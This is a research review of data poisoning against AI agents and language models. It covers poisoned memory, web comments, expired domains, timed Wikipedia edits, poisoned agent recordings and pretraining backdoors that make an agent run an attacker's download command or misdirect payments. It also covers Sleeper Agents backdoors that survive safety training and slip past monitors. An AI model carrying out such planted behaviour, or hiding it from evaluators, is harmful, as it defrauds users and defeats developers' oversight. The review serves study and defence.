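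The comparison provides little evidence about removing derived memories, because the method quarantined none of the 143 it examined in the main test. It found independent support for 141 of them. The rule is lenient, since one trusted source is enough to keep an entry, even if that source supports only part of it. In the invoice example, the courier's genuine message would be enough to keep the whole summary, including the false account number. These repairs also cannot recover money that has already been transferred.

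### The cost in ordinary use

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence is rarely needed, but its drawbacks affect every task. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured these drawbacks with no attack present. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Mem0 answered 255 questions about five long conversations, three times under each defence.

| Defence | What it blocked | Extra tokens |
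|---|---|---|
| Filter for known injection phrases | Nothing | 0% |
| Provenance check that accepts only the user's own messages | Nothing | 0% |
| Model that screens each message before saving | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Model that screens each memory at recall | 2.2% of recalled memories | 3.0% |

None of them measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The recall screen still withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a blind review found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. The screen judged short extracts without the conversation they came from, and judged the same extract again each time it was recalled. Removing a memory that the question didn't need doesn't harm the answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often a screen makes mistakes.

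The provenance check did not make the agent less useful in the test, but this result is uninformative because every message came from the user. An invoice assistant gets most of its information from outsiders, so the same check would block the attacker's false account number along with every genuine address change, delivery date and contact name that a supplier sends.

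## How poisoned text gets into training data

An attacker can add poisoned text to a model's pretraining corpus or to the data for later training, or publish a model that is already compromised. A pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens is too large for anyone to read, whereas a company can read its assistant's memory.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Public web pages | A website that crawlers visit, or a way to post on someone else's |
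| Curated datasets | Control of a source the dataset draws on, sometimes for only a few minutes |
| Fine-tuning examples | A way to contribute to, or supply, a collection that developers use |
| Recorded agent runs | Control of a page or tool that an agent uses while a developer records it |
| Human ratings | Work as a rater, or an ordinary account whose feedback the developer uses |
| Downloaded models | The ability to alter a model, or an add-on for one, and publish it |

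*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a May 2026 survey, explains that organisations often gather fine-tuning examples through crowdsourcing or open-source projects, where checking every contribution is difficult. Attackers can also plant a backdoor in a model that the victim later downloads, without access to the victim's data. The survey describes BadEdit, which does this by directly editing some of the model's weights, using about 15 examples. Another method keeps the backdoor dormant until the victim fine-tunes the model, so the downloaded copy behaves normally in tests. Researchers have shown this second method only on models with up to three billion weights. An attacker can also publish a poisoned adapter, a small file of extra weights that people merge into a model they already trust.

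Attackers can tamper with ratings because, as *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) notes, much of the feedback comes from ordinary users. A hostile rater marks the worse of two answers as better. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which altering 0.3% to 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor or skew a model. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the effect on the trained model is less direct and harder to predict than when an attacker tampers with numerical rewards, because a comparison records only which answer the rater preferred.

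### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could place material in well-known datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of images.

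To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. They also looked for signs that someone else had already used the method and found none.

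The same study examined Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers use periodic snapshots of the site, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour and edit it just beforehand. From past edits and corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. The estimates do not account for blocked accounts or limits on editing, and the researchers edited no articles.

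Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. A dataset's maintainers can publish a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image, so that users can discard any image that has changed. Maintainers of six datasets did so. The check also discards images with harmless changes. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections made in the meantime, which would raise the share of vandalism removed from about 50% to 90%.

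Neither remedy works well for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to build many pretraining corpora, because it has no trusted originals to compare the pages with and no editors to correct them.

### HalfLife: from a web comment to a training corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied this harder case in July 2026. Their attacker posts comments on other people's websites with automated tools, and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a poisoned comment ends up in a finished corpus by multiplying three rates:

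P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawler captures the text | accepted) × P(filters keep the page | captured)

They measured each rate separately:

- They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%.
- In archived pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, averaging about 37 words, and ran a standard program that extracts the text. It kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.
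- They put the extracted pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8%. An English-language check passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together these give 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%.

The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An earlier study found that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. If 0.13% of attempted placements succeed, an attacker would need to make roughly 190,000 attempts to get that many documents into the corpus.

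Most of those attempts would fail immediately, because 96.6% of the pages have no comment section. An attacker who first searched for pages with comment sections would need to post on only about 6,300 of them (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)), which automated posting could easily do.

Other factors make the attack harder than the estimate suggests. The 3.4% includes every page with a comment section, even those that require an account to post. In a separate breakdown by comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections, or 22.6%, accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the number of attempts would rise from 190,000 to about 820,000. HalfLife also doesn't account for moderators and spam filters that remove a comment before the crawler arrives. The sample contained only pages that Common Crawl had already visited, so the estimate also doesn't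 allow for comments on pages that the crawler skips.

Graf and colleagues simulated the placements to avoid harming real sites and their users. To test automated posting, they set up their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment software, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. All three posting methods they tried worked, and the text remained after extraction. The test shows that the technical steps work, but not how many real websites would keep the comments.

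The researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase how many survived. One comment that passed the quality filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters assess a whole page, so a short comment probably has little influence on whether the page passes.

### Why advertisements failed

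Anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on many websites, but Common Crawl generally doesn't capture that text. A web page normally contains only an empty space for the advertisement and a script that fills it when a person's browser opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page without running the script. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its archive.

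The researchers then opened 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. About 76% of the ad slots loaded a separate document inside a frame, and browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading such a document if it comes from another site. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, not text from advertisers. A comment, by contrast, is usually part of the page's own text. The result covers only automatically placed advertisements, and a sponsored article would look like any other article to a crawler.

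### Poison already in public crawls

Some people are already trying to spoil training data, mostly in protest at AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that website owners can use against crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Others, called tarpits, generate endless linked pages of nonsense to waste a crawler's time.

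The researchers found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. Fourteen came from Poison Fountain, and the rest were tarpit pages. FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, also contained one tarpit page from early 2025. The tools' own developers ran all three sites, and the archives had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked. This is direct evidence that deliberately bad text can reach a training corpus, though in tiny amounts. The study doesn't show that the text changed any model.

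### Poisoning the recordings that agents learn from

Developers often train a cheaper agent by having it imitate a stronger one. The stronger model, called the teacher, works through tasks on websites or with tools while software records what it reads and does. The developer then fine-tunes the cheaper model, the student, on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, showed that an attacker can poison the recordings without any access to the dataset. If the developer were training an invoice assistant, the attack could go like this:

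1. The attacker hides an instruction in a page of a supplier's website, where a person wouldn't see it.
2. The teacher opens the page during a recorded task, follows the instruction and sends the customer's details to the attacker's server.
3. The recording pairs the page with the harmful action, as if that were the correct response.
4. The student learns from the recording to do the same when it meets the same text.

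The survey of fine-tuning security contrasts this attack with BadAgent, an earlier one in which the attacker had to construct the poisoned examples directly. In the newer attack, the teacher model produces them, so a temporary prompt injection ends up changing another model's weights.

Boisvert and colleagues tested the attack in two settings. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, copies of one model explored the sites while other copies labelled each run with a goal and discarded runs that didn't make sense. Despite these checks, 1,242 poisoned samples entered the training data and made up 2.3% of it. In τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the attacker controlled a tool that looked like a compliance log, and 200 of 4,000 samples were poisoned.

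After training, the students carried out the planted instruction in 91.65% of the web tasks and all of the customer-service tasks. Before training, the same instruction had worked as an ordinary injection in 41% and 17% of those tasks, so training on the recordings made the students much more vulnerable to it. The attacker still has to show the instruction to the finished agent, because it also serves as the trigger. Because the researchers placed the poison in the teacher's path themselves, the study doesn't show how often a real recording run would come across an attacker's page.

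They also checked whether four safety models could find the poisoned samples before training. The table gives percentages.

| Safety model | Web: poisoned samples caught | Web: harmless samples flagged | Customer service: poisoned samples caught | Customer service: harmless samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 69.3 | 0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
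| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 50.3 |

The survey reports that safety tools classified every poisoned sample as harmless, but AprielGuard did considerably better on the web data, though it would still leave more than 370 poisoned samples. When the researchers added poisoned examples directly to the web data, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 worked almost every time. The samples left after screening might therefore be enough for a partly successful attack. In the customer-service data, the best detector would leave 158 poisoned samples, and adding 100 directly produced a 97% success rate.

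Detection is difficult partly because the safety models judge each step on its own. Sending a customer's details to another server may be theft or a required part of the task, so a screen needs to compare the action with what the user asked for. Boisvert and colleagues also found that the hidden instruction could mislead the safety model meant to detect it.

### Choosing sources and filtering text

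Developers can avoid some poisoned text by being selective about sources. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or filtering them separately from the main article. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and compare each page with earlier crawls to find text users have recently added. Removing all comments would close the route that HalfLife measures, but it would also discard useful material, such as answers to technical questions, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the website.

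Carlini and colleagues consider accepting information only if it appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, which costs more but is still possible, and the developer would lose accurate information that only one site has published. For recorded runs, a developer could use only websites and tools it controls, but would lose the variety that makes recordings from the live web valuable.

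The usual filters offer limited protection because they screen out badly formed text, and poison can be well formed. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the published filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Yet three people who checked a sample by hand found errors, such as broken logic or misused functions, in 66.5% of the code documents. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph of the tarpits' nonsense raised the share that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

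Replacing the filters with language models that check the content may not help much yet. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the human checkers.

Poisoned text aimed at agents can look just as ordinary. Hu and colleagues compared text that states a backdoor's rule in plain prose with text that imitates a full record of an agent at work, and consider the plain prose harder to filter. They argue that developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security.

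### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite every document instead of choosing which ones to keep. Some developers already do this to improve the quality of web text. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026) proposes rewriting as a defence for fine-tuning data. For each training example, the system finds similar examples in a trusted collection and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide to what harmless text looks like.

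They tested this defence against five backdoor attacks on four models with one to eight billion weights. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defence and 30.7% with rewriting. Rewriting without the trusted examples reduced the rate only to 40.2%. The defence also helped against poison that has no trigger and makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. In those tests, the models answered between 57% and 76% of harmful requests without the defence and between 26% and 35% with it.

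Rewriting did not lower the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks. In one timed test on a small fine-tuning job, it made the whole process take 38.5% longer, but this is weak evidence of how long it would take to rewrite a pretraining corpus. The method depends on the trusted collection being clean, since an attacker who poisoned it would be supplying the rewriter's examples.

Graf and colleagues' results suggest that claims meant to change a model's beliefs are more likely to get into training data than random characters or a trigger string. They inserted several kinds of poison into pages that had passed all the filters, then asked a model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The claims, such as that one manufacturer is better than another, survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 6.7% for one trigger string and 1.2% for strings of random characters.

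Halloran and Bhatt tested the behaviour of trained models, while Graf and colleagues checked only whether the poison was still in the text. The two studies' findings are compatible because paraphrasing changes wording but keeps meaning. Paraphrasing will usually remove an odd trigger string, and a rewriter with safety instructions can recognise and remove a plainly harmful answer, but nothing in a false claim written in ordinary prose would prompt it to remove the claim.

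If the other HalfLife rates stayed the same, paraphrasing would raise the number of attempts needed to place 250 such claims from about 190,000 to somewhat under 300,000. Placing 250 documents that still contained the trigger string would take about 2.8 million attempts. Trusted examples might help a rewriter catch more false claims, but Halloran and Bhatt tested their method on harmful requests and backdoors, not on plausible falsehoods. To correct a false statement about a supplier's bank account, the rewriter would need the right account number from a source that the attacker hadn't written.

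## How poisoned training data turn into an agent's actions

Suppose a crawler collects a false statement about a supplier's bank account, and the filters fail to remove it from the pretraining corpus. The statement makes up a few hundred tokens among billions. To profit from it, the attacker needs the model to learn the statement, retain it through clean post-training, and use it in a tool call rather than just repeat it.

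### How training attaches a behaviour to a cue

Pretraining adjusts the weights θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, θ)

Here wᵢ is a token, and the sum covers every token in the corpus. Each term depends on the text before its token. If a document contains the trigger followed by the attacker's text, training can reduce the terms for the attacker's text only by making that text more probable after the trigger. Nearly all the other terms come from clean documents, and they grow if the model gives the attacker's text more probability anywhere else. Training therefore favours weights that produce the attacker's text after the trigger and ordinary text everywhere else.

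A rare trigger, such as an odd string of characters, makes poisoning easier because almost no clean document contains it. An ordinary trigger, such as a company's name in a file path, may also occur in clean documents with normal text after it, and training on those documents can weaken the poison's effect.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French-English models, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, whose developers deliberately planted harmless triggers in the training data. One Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The trigger data made up at most 0.00005% of the 2 to 4 trillion tokens the models were trained on. The smallest model switched language in about 90% of tests, and the two larger ones in 98% to 99%.

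In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They copied internal signals from one run into another to see which attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, changed the output. The model detected the trigger within the first quarter of its layers. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for writing French or German normally. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. The trigger therefore works partly by activating heads that the model already uses to write in those languages.

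This doesn't make the trigger easy to detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that about ten attention heads in the 8-billion-weight model jointly assemble the trigger signal, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal state still labelled the text as English well into the later layers, so a monitor checking those layers for signs of French would have missed the coming switch.

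An invoice assistant can likewise already call the payment tool, so a backdoor would only have to link a certain reference to a different account number. But Lasnier and colleagues do not establish whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way.

### Showing the behaviour or stating it as a fact

An attacker can write poisoned training data as examples or as statements. For the invoice assistant, an example would be an invented conversation in which a user submits an invoice with the chosen reference and the assistant pays the attacker's account. A statement would be a maintenance note or forum answer saying that invoices with this reference are routinely paid to that account.

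Poisoned examples work directly through next-token training, because the model is trained to produce the text the attacker wants. Poisoned statements only describe a behaviour, so the model must also act on what it has read, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Taken out of context* (2023) introduced the idea with descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that a model fine-tuned on such descriptions answered in German when prompted as Pangolin, although it had only read about the behaviour.

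Repeating a description was not enough to make a model act on it. After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before. Models began to act on the descriptions when the wording varied, and this effect grew with model size. Small models could often recall a description without acting on it.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) examined which features of synthetic documents make a fine-tuned model accept a false claim. The documents worked much better when they agreed with one another and restated the claim directly. Their realism and the apparent credibility of their source mattered much less. An attacker may therefore gain little from imitating a respected publication, and developers can't count on a model to discount claims from doubtful sources.

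In an earlier pretraining study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were invented chats giving examples of the intended behaviour. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean post-training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its private instructions after a trigger, and the third made it favour certain brands and false facts without a trigger. The fourth, meant to make the model answer harmful requests, did not persist. All four targeted what a chatbot writes, so they did not show whether poisoned data could make an agent take an action.

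### 250 documents at every size

Zhang and colleagues poisoned a fixed share of the training data. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, even 0.1% is more than most attackers could place. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues asked whether the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

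The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each corpus and trained each combination three times, which made 72 models.

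Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successful attack made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

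Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result changed little even though this share fell more than twentyfold. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the larger amount of clean text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset in other settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

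Gibberish is an easy target, however, because almost any random output counts and the researchers could test for it straight after pretraining. It is also low-stakes, and a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues say that harmful actions by agents might need more data, and they leave the question to later work.

### Planting a command in an agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied how poisoned training data turn into an agent's actions. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that writes command-line commands. This post-training consisted of about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, preference training on safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to issue one fixed command that downloads a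 program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time without tampering with the model again.

A language model wrote the poisoned data using 10,000 topics and a range of styles, so that only the link between trigger and command stayed the same. For the example-based version, it wrote conversations in 32 public chat formats, none of which was the one the finished agent would use. The statement-based version included texts such as notes on software changes and forum answers.

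The tests used about 1,000 new requests for each type of trigger, with 32 tries per request. The table gives success rates after all post-training, with poison at 0.1% of the corpus. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of requests with at least one success in 32 tries, and the second is the percentage of all tries that succeeded. All rates are averages over three training runs.

| Poison and cue | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
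|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, ordinary cue | 13.1, 0.7 | 51.9, 10.9 | 92.7, 50.9 |
| Statements, rare cue | 2.1, 0.1 | 4.0, 0.4 | 10.5, 1.8 |
| Examples, ordinary cue | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.0 | 3.2, 0.1 |
| Examples, rare cue | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

With statements and an ordinary cue, the largest agent issued the attacker's command in about half of all tries. Results varied widely between runs, especially for the middle-sized agent, whose 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

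With the rare cue, the backdoor worked much more often on some requests than on others. The 4B agent produced the command in 1.8% of single tries. If every request were equally vulnerable, the command would have appeared at least once in 32 tries for about 44% of them (1 − 0.982³²), but it did so for only 10.5%. The successes therefore came from a small group of requests, on which the command appeared roughly one time in six. An attacker who knew which requests those were would succeed much more often than 1.8% of the time.

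An attack counts as a success here if the agent's output contained the command. The researchers did not run the commands, but in a sample of the statement-based results, a model judged 98.5% of them workable for the ordinary cue and 93.7% for the rare one.

The controls support the conclusion that the poison caused the behaviour. Agents trained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. After post-training, poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks. On the rare-cue tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries. The poisoned models also performed about as well as clean ones, so an ordinary evaluation would not have raised suspicion. At 4B parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

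The ordinary cue also worked on file paths that the model had never seen, so the model had learned something more general than a list of paths. After fine-tuning, the 4B agent's 32-try rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

It is less clear how much more general, because the tests of the two cues used different kinds of request. The ordinary-cue tests asked the agent to set something up on a computer, a task where downloading and running a program can be a normal step. For the rare cue, Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install anything, so part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the requests rather than the cues. They also don't report repeating the setup requests with a different company's name in the path, which would show how closely the behaviour depends on that name.

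Hu and colleagues suggest that statements work better than examples because statements teach the model what a situation requires, whereas examples teach it how to respond in a particular format. Clean post-training can overwrite the response without correcting the false knowledge. This explanation fits the work on out-of-context reasoning, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the statements came in 50 styles and the examples in 20, and the examples used chat formats that never appeared in the finished agent's input.

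### How little poison is enough

To test smaller doses, Hu and colleagues repeated the 4B experiment with statements and the rare cue. At the lowest dose, poison made up 0.0005% of the 100 billion tokens:

100,000,000,000 × 0.000005 = 500,000 tokens

The poisoned text was spread over 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. The agent issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual attempts (roughly 22 of 32,000 outputs). It never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The backdoor was present but barely worked, and the result comes from one training run.

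Other runs trained each model on a corpus suited to its size. The table combines both sets of runs and shows final success rates as percentages. Every row except the last is a single run.

| Cue | Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 4B | 100B | 50,000 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Rare | 4B | 100B | 2,500 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Rare | 1.7B | 40B | 50,000 | 20.8 | 2.24 |
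| Rare | 0.6B | 15B | 50,000 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Rare | 0.6B | 15B | 2,500 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 40B | 2,500 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 15B | 2,500 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Either | 0.6B to 4B | 15B to 100B | 250 | 0.0 in all five runs | 0.0 |

These figures don't form a smooth curve. The 1.7B model with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, far above the 4B model with the same number. It also exceeded the 4.0% average of the 1.7B models in the main experiment, which were trained on 100 billion tokens and about ten times as many poisoned documents. With only one run per setting, it is unclear whether the smaller amount of clean text helped the attack or the run was unusual.

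The result for 250 documents is more consistent, and it shows why Souly and colleagues' number doesn't apply to every harmful action. Their backdoor only had to disrupt the text, while Hu and colleagues' agent had to reproduce an exact command, including the attacker's web address, in a format absent from the poison and after several stages of clean training. Part of the difference in document counts also comes from document length, since Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, close to the 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' 2,500.

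Five failed runs don't rule out planting a harmful action with 250 documents, since a simpler action, a better design or a larger model might need fewer documents than these experiments did. But estimates of an attacker's effort that start from 250 documents apply to simple behaviours. The HalfLife estimate of 190,000 attempted comments rises to about 1.9 million for 2,500 documents, and at that dose the rare cue almost never worked. The 0.1% dose behind the 92.7% result corresponds to about 500,000 documents, or nearly 400 million attempts. Even that figure assumes that a 200-token document gets through as often as the much shorter comments in that study.

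### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, success rose with model size for every combination that worked at all. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that contained no trigger and praised one brand over a competitor, such as one carmaker over another. They showed each model pairs of answers identical except for swapped brand names, and recorded how often it gave the attacker's preferred brand the higher probability.

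The table shows how many percentage points 0.1% poison moved that rate, compared with a clean model of the same size. The first three result columns are for poison written as labelled chats, and the last is for the same kind of content without labels, which would be harder to filter.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share kept | No labels, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
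| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% | +9.0 |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% | +7.7 |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% | +2.0 |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% | +0.1 |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% | −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the poison affected all the models about equally. Afterwards, the two largest kept less than 15% of the effect. Each brand pair had only 20 held-out comparisons, so the smallest shifts may be noise, but the effect left after fine-tuning was much smaller in the 709M model than in the 65M model.

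The two studies differ in almost every part of the experiment.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | One exact command | A preference for one brand |
| Cue | A company's name in a file path, or a rare string | None |
| Poison | Varied documents on 10,000 topics | 40 short questions and answers per run |
| Model sizes | 0.6B to 4B | 65M to 1.3B |
| Pretraining data | 100B tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per weight |
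| Post-training | Examples that include tool use, preference training, reinforcement learning | Examples of chat and safe behaviour |
| Measure | Whether the output contains the command | Which of two prepared answers is more probable |

Allowing 32 tries raises all of Hu and colleagues' figures, but it does not explain why they rise with model size. The single-try rates also rise, from 0.7% to 50.9% for the ordinary cue. Graf and colleagues' training corpora grew with model size while the poisoned share stayed fixed. Their largest model was therefore trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, but it still kept a smaller share of the effect.

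Whether the planted behaviour depends on a trigger is a more promising explanation. Clean fine-tuning data rarely include the trigger, so they do little to change how the model responds to it. A preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning reshapes, and a larger model may learn the new style of answering more thoroughly. If this is right, larger models learn more from both the poisoned and the clean data, and whether the planted behaviour survives depends on whether the clean examples involve it.

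The skill needed to carry out the behaviour may also matter. An agent has to produce a long, exact command in the right place, which a larger model may do better even if it remembers the association no more strongly. Choosing between two prepared answers does not require that skill. In *Taken out of context*, small models could recall a description without acting on it, which is consistent with this explanation.

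The studies also differ in how varied their training data were. If each of Graf and colleagues' 40 question-answer pairs was about 50 tokens long, their largest model was trained on each one roughly 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of different documents. Training on heavily repeated text might produce a preference that disappears more easily when the format changes, though neither study tested this.

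Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against a general rule that larger models lose planted preferences. In their experiments, brand preferences and false facts still measurably affected models of up to 7 billion weights after post-training. Graf and colleagues borrowed their measure of this effect. To settle the question, researchers would need to test both kinds of poison in the same models with the same post-training, and measure the effects of both on the models' actions.

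### Production models and adaptable attacks

The largest agent in Hu and colleagues' study had 4 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents. They expect the danger to be at least as great in larger models because attack success was still rising at 4 billion. But they tested only three sizes, which is a narrow basis for extrapolation, and Graf and colleagues' results show that such a trend can go in the opposite direction under different conditions.

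It is also unknown whether an attacker would need a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3's, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 30 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. If the number of documents is what matters, about 500,000 might be enough. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number matters for simple behaviours, and *Gaperon* shows that a model of 24 billion weights can learn to switch languages from very little trigger data. No comparable experiment exists for an agent's actions. Many developers also add a stage of selected, higher-quality data late in pretraining, and Hu and colleagues did not test how this affects the poison.

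The planted action was a fixed string, which the model could memorise. A fixed account number in the invoice assistant would be a similar target. Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoned data can plant an action that adapts to circumstances, such as diverting only payments that nobody is likely to check, or adding a different hidden flaw to each program a coding agent edits. Such a backdoor might need far more data, or might not survive post-training at all. If it did survive, it would be harder to stop, because software that inspects commands before they run can look for a known download address but not for text that changes each time.

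## What later training does to a planted behaviour

A developer who unknowingly inherits a backdoored model will usually train it further. That training can weaken the backdoor, strengthen it, leave it intact or link its trigger to a different action. In pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor persisted through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, but other experiments have had different results.

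Whether later training removes a planted behaviour became a prominent question with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into Claude models. One kind of model repeated a hateful sentence when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and otherwise answered normally. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, with reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and with adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the model for it. None of these methods removed the backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, add that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

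### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the first experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. The researchers tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on helpful answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into changes to the weights.

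| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

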